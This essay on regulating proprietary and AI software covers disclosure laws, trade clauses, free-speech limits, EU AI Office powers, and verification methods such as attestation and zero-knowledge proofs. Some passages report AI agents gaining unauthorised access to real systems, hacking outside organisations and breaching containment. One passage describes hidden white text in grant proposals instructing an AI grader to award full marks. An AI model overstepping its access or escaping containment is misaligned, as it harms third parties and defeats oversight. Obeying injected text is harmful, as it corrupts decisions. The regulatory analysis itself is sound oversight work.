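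The CFTC revised the proposal in 2016 so that it would have required staff to obtain either a subpoena or a "special call" approved by a vote of the commissioners. The critics still objected because a special call would still have bypassed the subpoena process. In 2020, the CFTC withdrew the proposal and instead adopted broad principles that require exchanges to have rules to prevent, detect and limit disruptions caused by electronic trading.

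The CFTC can still subpoena code when it investigates a firm, so it gave up only routine access. That access might not have prevented the best-known failure of this kind, in 2012, when the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes because a technician had failed to copy new code to one of its eight servers. An inspector reading the new code would not have known that one server was still running the old version. A rule requiring trading firms to keep records of what runs on each server, and to show them on request, would have addressed that danger and exposed far less of their trading strategies.

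### Contracts and the gap between vendor and customer

A vendor may say that its contract forbids the customer to reveal how a product works. Such terms can be useful, since a vendor will tell customers more if it trusts them to keep it confidential. But a contract binds only those who agree to it, and it generally can't cancel a duty imposed by law. A customer that fears a lawsuit may still hesitate to disclose, so a disclosure law should expressly override confidentiality clauses.

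Companies have also used contracts against outside researchers. X sued two nonprofits that had collected posts from its platform to study hate speech. Law360's *9th Circ. Judges Doubt X's Claims Against Anti-Hate Group* reports that appeal judges seemed sceptical of X's claims at a hearing in autumn 2026. One questioned X's claim for damages under its contract, and another doubted that the nonprofits could be liable for publishing true information. These questions are only a rough guide to how the judges will rule.

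A vendor's customer often has nothing to disclose because the vendor never gave it the information. In CK's case, the phone company refused the contract, but the credit agency had calculated the score. A bank that uses another company's AI model to assess borrowers is in the same position as the phone company. Piernot observes in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* that the organisation with the legal duty to explain a decision often lacks the evidence to do so. Its logs may show an AI service's inputs and outputs, but not the model version, instructions, retrieved documents, settings or thresholds that produced the result.

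Suppose a bank refuses a loan in March and the applicant complains in September, after the vendor has replaced the model twice. Rerunning the application on the current model won't show why the March version refused it, and nobody can find out if neither company kept the version number and settings.

Buyers don't always know what to ask for. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), a group of British regulators, held workshops with 23 vendors and buyers of algorithmic systems in 2022. The DRCF's *Transparency in the procurement of algorithmic systems* reports that some buyers didn't know enough to understand performance figures, and that procurement teams had asked vendors questions as basic as whether a product contained an algorithm. Vendors said they found it hard to inform customers while protecting commercially sensitive information. They also complained of standard questionnaires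 full of irrelevant questions.

Unequal bargaining power makes the gap worse. A small bank, for example, can't insist that a large cloud provider rewrite its standard contract. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), by the British Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, concludes that AI developers have far too much freedom to pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems, which are often less powerful and less able to spot risks.

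Legislators can require disclosure for every bank at once. DORA already requires contracts for critical or important functions to give financial firms and their supervisors rights to inspect and audit the provider. A law on deployed AI systems could similarly require vendors to record the model version, instructions, retrieved documents and settings behind each important decision, and to give the customer the information it needs to explain that decision. Vendors could send anything too sensitive for the customer directly to the regulator.

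### Source-code clauses in trade agreements

Many recent trade agreements forbid governments from demanding source code from the other side's companies as a condition of selling or using software in their markets. The clause appears in the CPTPP, a Pacific trade pact that the UK has joined, and in the EU's agreement with the UK. Its supporters want to stop governments from forcing foreign companies to hand over their technology. A software company has good reason to fear that a government will pass its code to a local competitor, and that country's courts may offer little protection.

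Jones, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *AI Governance and the Future of Digital Trade Policy*, doubt that treaty clauses against forcing companies to hand over source code do much good. The governments accused of this practice have not signed treaties that contain the clauses. Normally, only a government can bring a dispute under them, so a software company depends on its own government to act.

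The argument over AI regulation is mostly about the exceptions. The CPTPP's source-code article lets governments require changes to code so that it complies with the law, but doesn't expressly let them see the code. Later American agreements let regulators and courts obtain code for a specific investigation, which leaves little room for routine inspection. The UK's agreement with Ukraine also covers inspections and examinations, including those by a "designated conformity assessment body". Under all these agreements, governments can also try to use general exceptions, such as those for public order or health, but Jones and colleagues consider these very limited.

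Jones and colleagues think even the UK–Ukraine exception is too narrow. The agreement doesn't define a designated conformity assessment body, so private auditors might not qualify. The exception also doesn't cover mediators, arbitrators, or worker and consumer groups that want to check a system before anyone uses it. It is also unclear what counts as source code. Jones and colleagues argue that the term could include training data and even the interfaces through which outsiders send a system questions, in which case the clause could obstruct black-box tests too.

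That last reading seems a stretch, since interfaces exist for outsiders to use, but a cautious government might still drop a useful rule to avoid a trade dispute. Jones and colleagues report that the EU had to narrow its ambitions for the AI Act because of its trade commitments. The original proposal also gave notified bodies access to source code. Söderlund suggests that this access may have been removed for a different reason, because companies feared these bodies would not keep the code confidential.

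The CPTPP's clause, the oldest of these, is in one way the most permissive for infrastructure software, because its ban applies only to mass-market software and excludes software used for critical infrastructure. The drafters may not have considered products like Windows or CrowdStrike's Falcon, which are sold widely and also run in hospitals and banks. The clause in the later agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada does not exclude critical infrastructure software.

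The United States withdrew its support for these clauses in October 2023 to leave itself more room to regulate. New Zealand stopped negotiating them after a tribunal found that the CPTPP's clause did not adequately address Māori concerns about bias in algorithms. As of October 2024, the UK, the EU, Japan, Singapore and Australia were still including such clauses in new agreements.

Jones and colleagues would prefer to remove the clauses and rely on stronger trade secret rules. If the clauses stay, they want an exception for any assessment by a regulator or on its behalf. Drafters of domestic law can reduce the risk in the same way, by having private auditors act for the regulator. They can also ask for information other than code. The UK–Ukraine clause covers an algorithm embedded in source code but not a prose description of it, and none of these clauses bars a regulator from asking how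 a vendor releases its updates.

### Free speech and compelled disclosure

American courts treat a law that makes a company publish information as a restriction on speech under the First Amendment. The companies' strongest argument is that a government can use compelled reports to influence what it could not control directly. For example, a social network that has to report publicly on how it handles "hate speech" will feel pressure to remove what officials dislike. Supporters of these laws reply that governments have long required companies to publish facts, such as their accounts and the origin of their meat, without controlling their opinions.

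The outcome often depends on which of three legal standards a court applies. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) describes these standards.

| Standard | When courts use it | What the government must show |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | By default, when a law dictates what someone must say | The law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest; few laws survive |
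| Intermediate scrutiny | For commercial speech, such as advertising | The law directly advances a substantial interest and demands no more than necessary |
| *Zauderer* review | For some required disclosures in commerce | The information is factual and uncontroversial, reasonably related to a substantial interest, and not unduly burdensome to provide; most laws survive |

Courts have become less willing to use the most lenient standard. In 2018 the Supreme Court refused to apply it to notices that California required in pregnancy centres, because the notices concerned abortion, a controversial subject. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, blocked a state law that required social media companies to report how they moderate categories such as hate speech and misinformation. It applied strict scrutiny, but suggested that a law could require companies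 to publish their existing policies. California settled the case in 2025. The Ninth Circuit also blocked a requirement that online services report the risks their products pose to children, because companies would have had to give opinions on what content is harmful.

The same court drew a similar line in November 2026, in a case on California's climate disclosure laws. *Court blocks California from enforcing climate disclosure laws* (Stempel, 2026) reports that the US Chamber of Commerce and other business groups won a partial victory. The state may require large companies to report their own greenhouse gas emissions and those from the energy they buy. But according to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026), the court found that two other requirements probably violate the First Amendment: reporting indirect emissions from sources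 such as suppliers and customers, and publishing reports on climate-related financial risks.

xAI's lawsuit is the first major test for AI developers. The company argues that AB 2013 also violates its freedom of speech. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to block the law while the case continues. The judge treated the training-data summaries as commercial speech because they help people compare AI models, but applied the intermediate standard and warned that xAI might still win later. The Knight Institute, which works on free speech, took California's side in *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), a brief arguing that people need this information to make informed decisions. The Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on 18 November and had published no decision ten days later, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*.

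Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to make companies disclose facts about their products, but not make them adopt the government's view of contested issues. By that standard, a law could safely require a security vendor to publish the share of machines that receives each update first. Requiring the vendor to publish an opinion on whether its popularity endangers the country's hospitals would be riskier, although that is closer to what a regulator of systemic risk wants to know.

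California's SB 53 requires both kinds of statement. A developer's safety framework looks like an existing policy, and the 2024 ruling suggested that a state may require companies to publish their existing policies. A published assessment of catastrophic risk looks more like the climate-risk reports the court blocked. The comparison isn't exact, because SB 53 lets developers choose their own thresholds and describe their own methods.

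A drafter can reduce the risk by requiring companies to publish facts and to send judgements to the regulator in confidence. Companies could still challenge the duty to file confidential reports, but they would find it harder to argue that the state was making them deliver its message to the public. Separate clauses for the two duties would also help, because a court that strikes down one could then leave the other in force, as the Ninth Circuit did with California's emissions rules.

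## Checking a proprietary system without publishing it

A regulator with a legal right to see a lender's model in confidence still has two practical problems. Anyone who sees the model could leak it, and a test in April doesn't show whether customers get the same model in June. Remedies range from inspecting the model in a locked room to using cryptographic proofs.

*Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2016) makes the best-known case that an authority can prove it followed a fair procedure without publishing its code. Publishing the code can expose private data or help tax cheats avoid an audit, and it may not show whether the procedure was fair. If a government publishes the program behind its visa lottery, for example, outsiders still can't tell whether an official ran it once or kept rerunning it until a friend won.

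Kroll and colleagues focus on procedural regularity, meaning that an authority should fix its rules before it sees any applications, apply the same rules to everyone and be unable to rig a random draw. The authority can prove all this while keeping the rules secret, but only if its programmers build the system to produce the evidence, because an authority that kept no record of its rules can't prove later what they were.

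| Method | What the regulator ends up knowing | Whom or what it must trust | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secured room | Whatever its staff can find in the files supplied | The owner, to supply the right files | Months of expert time |
| Auditor bound to confidence | The auditor's findings | The auditor and the owner | Fees |
| Protected computing environment | The results of agreed tests on a model it never sees | The chip maker and the test program | Setting it up; a small slowdown |
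| Attestation | Which program started on a machine | The chip maker and whoever lists the approved programs | Little for each check |
| Commitment | Whether a file is the one the owner fixed earlier | A standard mathematical function | Minutes of computing |
| Zero-knowledge proof | That a particular model produced a particular answer | Cryptographic assumptions and the checking program | Often 40 to 100 times the computing that the answer took |

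### Locked rooms and outside auditors

For an inspection in a secured room, the owner puts its code, model and records on computers with no internet connection. Inspectors leave their phones outside, work with tools that both sides have approved, and take away only notes that the owner has checked for secrets. The law should limit what the owner may remove from these notes, because otherwise the owner could delete an embarrassing finding by calling it a secret.

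Inspectors can examine a system as thoroughly as their skills allow, but the work is slow. Barr's review of Toyota's throttle code took four people about 18 months. Inspectors also depend on the owner to provide the right files. NASA never received the code for Toyota's second chip, and an AI company could just as easily supply an outdated model.

To help with the second problem, inspectors can run each file through a cryptographic hash function before they leave. The function turns a file of any size into a short string of characters called its fingerprint. The same file always gives the same fingerprint, and changing one character of the file gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same fingerprint. An inspector can therefore take the 64-character fingerprint out of the room and use it years later to check whether the owner is still using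 the same file.

A regulator without the staff to examine a system can send an independent auditor, who signs a confidentiality agreement, inspects the system and reports the findings. The regulator should keep the right to see the evidence behind those findings, because otherwise it has to trust the auditor instead of the owner. An auditor with many clients also becomes a target for thieves, as a regulator holding every vendor's code would.

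Preparing records for an outside reviewer can itself reveal problems. In July 2026, after searching about 141,000 test transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff were later gathering transcripts to share with the research group METR when they found a fourth incident in a set the search had missed. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

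### A sealed computer for the model and the tests

Sometimes neither side wants to show the other what it has. A lender wants to protect its model, and a regulator wants to keep its crisis scenarios secret so that the lender can't prepare for them. A protected computing environment, which engineers call a trusted execution environment, lets them run the test anyway:

1. The lender and the regulator agree on a small test program that puts a set of questions to a model and outputs only the scores. Both sides read its code.
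2. A computer starts the program in an area of memory that the processor encrypts and isolates, so that even the computer's owner can't look inside.
3. The processor signs a statement of which program is running, and both sides check it.
4. The lender sends its model and the regulator sends its questions, both in encrypted form. Only the test program can decrypt them.
5. The program outputs the scores and deletes everything else.

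The regulator gets scores for a model it has never seen. But the regulator can't follow up a strange answer unless the program was written to release some answers as well. It would be sensible to agree beforehand that the program outputs the 50 worst answers.

This method would also let two competing banks look for shared errors without a supervisor who can see both models. They could load their lending models, run the same past applications through both and release only the number of applications that both models got wrong.

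### Attestation and the grant-scoring design

The processor's signed statement is an attestation. It can cover everyday decisions as well as tests, as Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, proposes for public agencies that use AI to help score research proposals. Applicants who knew the model and its scoring rules could write for the machine, so the agency wants to keep both secret. But a rejected applicant may want evidence that the agency used the model it had approved. The design works like this:

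1. The agency publishes the fingerprints of its approved model, scoring rules and instructions in a log that nobody can quietly edit.
2. When a proposal arrives, the agency records the fingerprint of the original file. It then strips out hidden content, such as white text telling the AI to award full marks, and notes anything suspicious.
3. The processor measures the program, model and scoring rules that it has loaded, and signs the result.
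4. The model scores the cleaned proposal inside the protected environment, which signs a record of the input, the output and the time.
5. An auditor compares the record with the public log and with the original file. A human panel makes the funding decision.

The auditor can confirm that the approved model scored the proposal under the approved rules and that nobody changed the score afterwards. Bicakci adds that this doesn't make the score fair or scientifically sound. At the second step, the agency cleans the file outside the protected environment, where the processor can't verify what was done. An auditor who suspects that the agency removed a strong paragraph therefore has to repeat the cleaning on the original file. An agency that keeps its own list of approved models can also approve any model, so Bicakci would prefer an independent body to keep the list.

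Bicakci does not report measurements of the design's overhead, but protected hardware adds fairly little. In 2024 the company Phala measured a slowdown of under 7% for most typical language-model queries on Nvidia's H100 chips.

The more serious drawback is dependence on the hardware maker. In October 2025, academic researchers published an attack called TEE.fail, which uses a device costing under $1,000 to read the traffic between a server's processor and its memory. They used it to extract keys that Intel's chips use for attestation, and someone with such a key can forge a statement that an approved program is running. The attacker needs physical access to the server, which a lender has if it runs its own servers. A drafter can reduce the risk by requiring someone other than the lender to host the machine.

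### Commitments

Fingerprints make some checks possible without special hardware. If a lender publishes its model's fingerprint in March, it can't later show the regulator a different model and claim it's the same one.

A plain fingerprint doesn't always keep a small model secret. The toy lending program described earlier had only two weights, a and b. If each could take 1,000 values, a competitor could compute the fingerprints of all million combinations in seconds and see which one matched. The lender therefore mixes in a long random number, which it keeps to itself:

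published fingerprint = hash(model file, settings, random number)

Cryptographers call this a commitment. It hides the model but ties the lender to it.

The random number makes it harder for a regulator to tell which banks share a model, because twenty banks running identical copies would publish twenty different fingerprints. To find shared models, the regulator should ask each bank for a fingerprint of the original model it bought, computed without the random number and before any adaptation. This fingerprint would not reveal the model's weights, because a large model has far too many for anyone to guess. Matching fingerprints would reveal a shared model even if the banks label it differently.

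The lender's commitment to a model in March doesn't show that it still used that model in June. The easiest way to check is to make the lender commit to its log of decisions too, then rerun a random sample of them on the committed model. Suppose the lender secretly used another model for 5% of decisions, and that model gives a different answer one time in ten. Then 0.5% of the logged answers will differ from the committed model's. A sample of 100 has a 39% chance of including at least one of these (1 − 0.995^100), and a sample of 600 has a 95% chance. This may be enough for a regulator with access to the model. Applicants don't have that access, so they would have to trust the regulator's findings.

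### How a zero-knowledge proof works

A zero-knowledge proof lets anyone check a decision without seeing the model. It convinces the reader that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. In the lender's case, the statement would be that the model with this fingerprint, given this application, produces this answer. In outline, the lender's computer does the following:

1. It writes the model's calculation as a very long list of equations in whole numbers.
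2. It runs the model and commits to every intermediate result, so that it can't change any of them later.
3. It combines the equations into a claim that two polynomials are equal. If even one equation is false, the polynomials differ.
4. It evaluates both polynomials at a random point that it can't choose, and shows that the values match and fit the committed results. Random numbers mask everything that would otherwise reveal the weights.

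One point is enough because two different polynomials of degree d can agree at no more than d points. If d is a million and the computer must use a point drawn from 2^124 possibilities, a false claim passes with probability at most 10^6 / 2^124, or about 5 × 10^−32. Real systems chain many such checks, all using the same principle.

### One lender, from first test to update

Take a lender that uses the toy program with a = 1, b = 0 and an approval cutoff of 50.

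1. On 2 March, the lender publishes a fingerprint, F1, in a public log. It covers the weights and the cutoff.
2. In April, the regulator tests the model in confidence. Its staff first compute the fingerprint themselves, using the lender's random number, and confirm that it is F1. The regulator then publishes the test results for F1.
3. In June, Bob applies for a loan. He scores 40, and the lender refuses him. It sends him the data that it gave the model, with a proof that model F1 refuses an applicant with those data.
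4. Bob's phone, or a consumer group, checks the proof against the F1 in the public log.

Bob now knows that his decision came from the model the regulator tested. He has to trust the regulator's tests, but he doesn't have to trust the lender or a chip maker. The log must be public, since otherwise the lender could give Bob one fingerprint and Ann another. The fingerprint must also cover everything that affects the answer. Ann scores 60, so a lender that raised its cutoff to 65 would refuse her without changing the model's weights. For a chatbot, that would include its instructions, filters and tools.

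On 1 July, the lender replaces the model. The new version has a new fingerprint, F2. If F2 makes a decision that F1 would not have made, the lender can't produce a valid proof that F1 made it. Anyone who checks can see that the decision came from a model the regulator hasn't tested. *AViD Workshop 2026* describes this as a main benefit of such proofs, since earlier test results may not hold for a modified model.

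The fingerprint doesn't show how much has changed. Correcting a typing error and replacing the whole model both produce a string that looks nothing like the old one. A law that required a full retest after every change would discourage lenders from fixing small faults, so the regulator needs a quicker way to tell minor updates from major ones.

One option is for the lender to prove how it made F2, for example that it started from F1 and trained it further on a declared set of loans. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) report in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* that proving one such training step takes two to four minutes for models with 3 to 13 billion parameters (weights), about a thousand times as long as the step itself. Proving a 1,000-step update would take about 50 hours at three minutes per step, which is slow but feasible for a model that changes every few months. The proof would only show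 how the lender made F2, so a regulator would want test results as well.

*zkLLMPoT* (2026) describes a method in which a developer commits to a model's weights once, at release, and can then prove how well the model does on inputs that an auditor chooses. According to Xia and colleagues, a proof for one 512-token input takes 131 seconds with a 13-billion-parameter model. At that rate, 10,000 test applications would take one graphics chip about 15 days, or 15 chips about one day. The real times may be longer, because *zkLLMPoT* adds up timings of separate operations on synthetic data.

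Urgent repairs need a separate rule. If the lender finds on a Saturday that F1 is approving fraudsters, it should be able to switch to F2 at once, provided it logs the change and the regulator runs its crisis scenarios on F2 within a few days. The lender should also keep F1, in case someone challenges a decision from June.

### What proofs cost for large models

Until recently, such proofs were too slow for the models that companies use. In 2024, a system called zkLLM needed more than 13 minutes to prove one pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens. In April 2026, Bicakci still considered proofs impractical for models with tens of billions of parameters. By November, two systems had produced proofs for models of that size or larger.

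One of them is FlashProve, introduced in Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026). The company argues that users currently can't tell whether a routing service has swapped in a cheaper model or an attacker has tampered with the answers. The other is Sable, which Solberg built for auditors of models whose weights are public (*Sable*, 2026). The table compares them with zkLLM and two systems that check only random samples of the computation. The systems ran on different hardware, so the times are only roughly comparable.

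| System | Parameters | Time to prove | Proof size | Time to check | Does it hide the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 7 billion | 388 s | 0.2 MB | 2.4 s | Yes |
| FlashProve | 400 billion, of which each token uses about 17 billion | About 9 s for 1,024 tokens, on average | 19 MB | 17 s | Yes |
| Sable | 32 billion | 92.5 s for 4,096 tokens | 141 MB | 19 s | No |
| Lightweight proofs | 7 billion | Milliseconds | 3.4 MB | 0.01 s | No; each proof reveals some |
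| FlashProve-Next | 0.6 billion | 450 s | 8 MB | 0.01 s | Meant to, but the argument that it does is unfinished |

Pogorelec (2026) gives FlashProve's figures in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*. Proving takes about 72 times as much computing per chip as running the model normally, and about 94 times at the heaviest load tested. Committing to the weights also takes the owner 39 minutes, and one commitment covers around 16 million requests.

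The total cost depends on the number of decisions. A lender that makes 10,000 decisions a day, each on an application of 1,024 tokens, would need slightly more than one H100 chip running around the clock. A chatbot used 100 million times a day would need about 10,800 chips. FlashProve also suits a yes-or-no decision better than a conversation because, as Solberg explains, each proof by default covers only the one token that follows the text. One token is enough for "refuse", but not for a letter giving the reasons. Most lenders' scoring models are also far smaller than any model in the table and would take much less computation to prove.

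Sable's proofs cover a whole reply and take 41 to 50 times the computing time of the original answer. Solberg puts the price of a 4,096-token request at 6.4 cents. Each Sable proof leaks a little information, and about 20,000 of them would reveal the model's weights. A lender that used Sable to prove 10,000 decisions a day would reveal its secret model's weights in two days.

The start-up Attestable has reported faster results. *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, from noze, describes them as alpha benchmarks with a limit of 16,000 tokens. Xia and colleagues list Attestable's speed as 53 tokens a second for a 31-billion-parameter model on one H100.

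FlashProve and Sable both produce proofs for a version of the model that calculates in whole numbers, whereas companies usually run models on rounded decimals. A proof needs a calculation with exactly one right answer, and with rounded decimals the answer can depend on the order of addition. On most computers, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. The whole-number version is a slightly different model. Sable's picks a different next token from the original in 13.7% of positions, and scores 81.8% on a standard test of general knowledge, compared with 83.2% for the original.

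Song (2026) objects in *FlashProve-Next* that such a proof is about a copy, not the model that customers use. That is right if the company keeps serving the original. A regulator can avoid the problem by testing the whole-number version and requiring the lender to serve it. Solberg has shown that this is practical, with software that runs Sable's version at 79% to about 109% of the speed of a common compressed format when generating text, although it is much slower at reading long prompts in bulk.

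Song would leave the company's model as it is, have the company commit to its weights, hidden instructions and settings, and check random parts of the calculation within a margin for rounding. With the check's default settings, however, a company could get almost half of the computation wrong every time and still pass. Song chose those defaults to catch wholesale cheating, such as switching to a cheaper model. A regulator could set a stricter limit, but checking would take more work. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) also relies on samples, which keeps its proofs to milliseconds. Each proof includes some of the model's weights, so the method suits a regulator bound to confidentiality better than the public.

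The checking program matters more than the one that makes the proofs, because a fault in the checker could let a false proof through. The program that makes the proofs could also leak the weights if it had a fault. FlashProve has two checkers. The team proved in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, that the slower one accepts only statements covered by its security theorem. The faster one gave the same result as the slower one on every test proof. Pogorelec adds that Anthropic doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code match in every detail.

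### Valid proofs of wrong decisions

Zero-knowledge proofs and attestation establish which program ran, but judging whether the program is any good requires tests, defect logs and incident reports. A zero-knowledge proof would not have helped the subpostmasters whom British courts convicted on Horizon data. It would have shown that Horizon ran exactly as Fujitsu had written it, faults included, and might have made the courts more confident in the false shortfalls. Attestation would likewise have confirmed that millions of machines were running genuine CrowdStrike software on the morning they crashed.

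An owner can also prove that its program has a stated property, such as that changing an applicant's sex never changes the answer. But the chosen property may be the wrong one. A model could pass that check and still refuse far more women than equally reliable men, because it penalises career breaks. Kim (2017) makes this objection to Kroll and colleagues in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination*, arguing that constraints programmers set in advance can't guarantee a fair result because the causes of bias often lie in society and not in the code. This is a good reason to keep testing outcomes, and those tests are more useful with a proof that the tested model is the one deployed. Shared errors are even harder to rule out this way, because each proof covers only one bank's model. All twenty banks could issue valid proofs and still refuse the same sound borrowers.

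The data that go into the model need separate checks. If a clerk types Bob's income as 4,000 instead of 40,000, the lender can still prove that its model refused an applicant with an income of 4,000. Employers and credit agencies could sign the records they supply, which would stop the lender from altering them, but a signed record can still be wrong. Bob is most likely to notice the missing zero, so a law that requires proofs should also require the lender to show him the data used in his case.

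## Acting on what is disclosed

Information about shared software lowers risk only if someone acts on it. A competent person has to read it in time, ask for whatever is missing, and get the company to change something. An authority also has to be able to punish companies that withhold information or lie, or the disclosures may not be worth reading.

Suppose a security vendor's records would show that it sends some updates to every customer at once. The vendor answers the regulator's questions fully and honestly with a probability of 80%. If it does, someone who understands the answer reads it before an accident with a probability of 50%. The authority then orders a change with a probability of 50%, and the vendor makes the change in time with a probability of 80%. The probability that disclosure removes the danger is:

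0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 16%

Doubling the length of the questionnaire may raise none of these figures and could lower the second figure. Hiring enough readers to raise the second figure to 100% would double the total to 32%. New York City's enforcement of its hiring law failed largely at this step.

### What the AI Office can do

The EU's AI Office has had powers over every step since 2 August 2026.

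| Power | What the AI Office can do | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Request information | Demand documents and answers from any developer of a general-purpose model | Article 91 |
| Evaluate | Test a model, or appoint independent experts to do it | Article 92 |
| Order measures | Make a developer comply or reduce a risk; restrict, withdraw or recall a model | Article 93 |
| Fine | Up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Article 101 |

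*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) explains that lawmakers meant the Office to escalate through the first three powers. It would normally evaluate a model only if the documents were insufficient or its scientific advisers had raised an alert. If a developer offers commitments that deal with a systemic risk, the Commission can also make them binding and take no further action.

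Stan (2026) points out in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that refusing an information request is itself punishable. The maximum fine for a developer with a turnover of $50 billion is $1.5 billion, whereas California's SB 53 caps its penalty at $1 million per violation.

The detailed rules are in the European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026). The Commission can demand a model's source code and weights, access to the machines that host it, and every level of access that the developer's own staff have. It can also make the developer switch off any logging that would trace the evaluators' work. Otherwise, the developer could read the regulator's secret crisis scenarios in its own logs and train the next version on them. But switching off this logging would also make it harder to spot a thief using an evaluator's account.

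The same rules discourage exaggerated claims of secrecy. The Commission can require a company to justify its claim for each document and supply a version with the secrets blacked out. If the company doesn't, the Commission may assume that the document contains no secrets.

None of these powers is fast enough to stop a bad update. CrowdStrike's faulty file did its damage in 78 minutes, whereas a developer has at least 21 days to answer the Commission's preliminary findings. In an emergency, the Commission can keep a model off the market before it opens proceedings, if it has made a preliminary finding of a breach. But if twenty banks run on that model, withdrawing it overnight could cause the kind of outage the regulator fears. The threat of withdrawal is credible only if the regulator already knows who depends on the model and has made sure they have an alternative.

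### The first requests for information

According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026. Mätzler's firm represents developers in the EU and had found the Office very cooperative until then. The requests showed that the Office now expected developers to have worked out which rules apply to their models, prepared the documents, and either signed the Code of Practice or complied in another way. Developers of models with systemic risk also had to answer questions about their duties to assess and reduce that risk.

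Only some developers received a request. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports that the questions covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the Commission had left out some developers because it had recently been in close dialogue with them. This is understandable for a small office, but the Office can't compare answers from a conversation with one company to answers from a questionnaire sent to another. Christoph had suggested sending requests to everyone who signed the Code, which would have given the Office a baseline.

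Virkkunen described the requests in two speeches in October. In Dublin, she said they addressed "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used" (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). A few days earlier, she had told the Office's scientific advisers that the security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

By then the Commission was also asking OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents that summer in which their agents had hacked outside organisations, as *KI-Angriffe* (2026), from the news agency dpa-AFX, reported on 9 October. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged these documents insufficient, according to a Euronews report that Constantin relays.

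The Commission does not appear to have published its reasons, but its questions give some idea of what was missing. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the Commission asked about every case in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what the companies had since changed in their risk assessments and their safety and security practices. A company that volunteers a report decides which incidents to include and where to stop looking. Anthropic, for example, found a fourth incident only while gathering transcripts for an outside reviewer. A formal request also exposes the company to a fine for an incomplete or misleading answer, which would be harder to impose for a voluntary report.

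The Commission has since asked for more information. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) relays a report that the Commission wants to know whether new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings could open in December or January, though the Commission would say only that it was assessing the replies. More than four months after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, the Commission has used only the first of its powers. Proceedings would test whether the Act's exemption for research protects the companies.

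### Who reads the answers

The unit that evaluates advanced models had 36 staff when the powers took effect, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. In a reply to a member of the European Parliament, Virkkunen put the AI safety unit at over 40 people, most with technical backgrounds, out of more than 140 in the whole Office (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). The two figures may reflect different dates or ways of counting, but the difference hardly matters. Barr's review of Toyota's code took four people 18 months. Even if they did nothing else, 36 people could carry out only nine reviews of that size at once, and they also have to read model reports, handle incidents and defend their decisions in court.

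Christoph considers the Office badly under-resourced and cites the think tank Pour Demain's recommendation that the staff supervising general-purpose models grow to at least 160 by 2030. In an open letter summarised by Uuk, Pour Demain and others also ask the EU to build the capacity to check what developers declare, including their computing power and test results.

The European Commission has appointed 60 outside experts to a Scientific Panel, which can alert the Office to systemic risks and advise it on how to test models. The panel wrote some of the questions that went to OpenAI and Anthropic. Its members include Marius Hobbhahn, whose company, Apollo Research, has an agreement to place evaluators inside OpenAI. Before appointing experts to evaluate a model, the Commission has to consider any contracts they have had with its developer, or with another developer, in at least the previous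 twelve months. The rule is sensible, but few people know how to evaluate a frontier model, and many of them work with the companies that make these models. A regulator that wants independent evaluators will probably have to train and pay some of its own.

The Office can also learn from whistleblowers and from companies that build products on someone else's model. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) announced a secure channel for each group. The companies' channel could be especially useful for shared dependencies, because software vendors may notice within hours if a developer changes the model they build on.

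The AI Office supervises only part of the software that banks and hospitals run. It has no authority over security products that contain no general-purpose AI model. From December 2027, the Cyber Resilience Act will let national authorities order the makers of such products to fix or withdraw them. If a bank builds its own chatbot on another company's model, the AI Office supervises the model and a national authority supervises the chatbot, so the two will have to exchange what they learn.

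### What happened under the Digital Services Act

The EU has had more practice with social networks. The Digital Services Act has applied to the largest platforms and search engines since August 2023. The Commission can demand their data, make them explain how their algorithms work, inspect their premises and fine them up to 6% of worldwide turnover. In January 2025 it ordered X to hand over internal documents about its recommendation algorithm and to preserve records of any changes for the rest of the year. The requirement to preserve records is worth copying for any system that changes often.

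The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency, which the Commission set up in 2023 within its own research service, mainly in Seville, does much of the technical reading. Its data scientists and other researchers test platforms and examine what the companies submit. The centre cannot penalise companies itself, but its work helps the officials who can to know what to ask.

The Act also gives outside researchers the right to study data a platform has already made public and, since October 2025, to apply for internal data. A national authority decides whether the applicant is independent of commercial interests, can protect the data and needs it to study a systemic risk. This lets more people examine the data at little cost to the regulator, but researchers choose topics that interest them and may never look at files that are important but dull.

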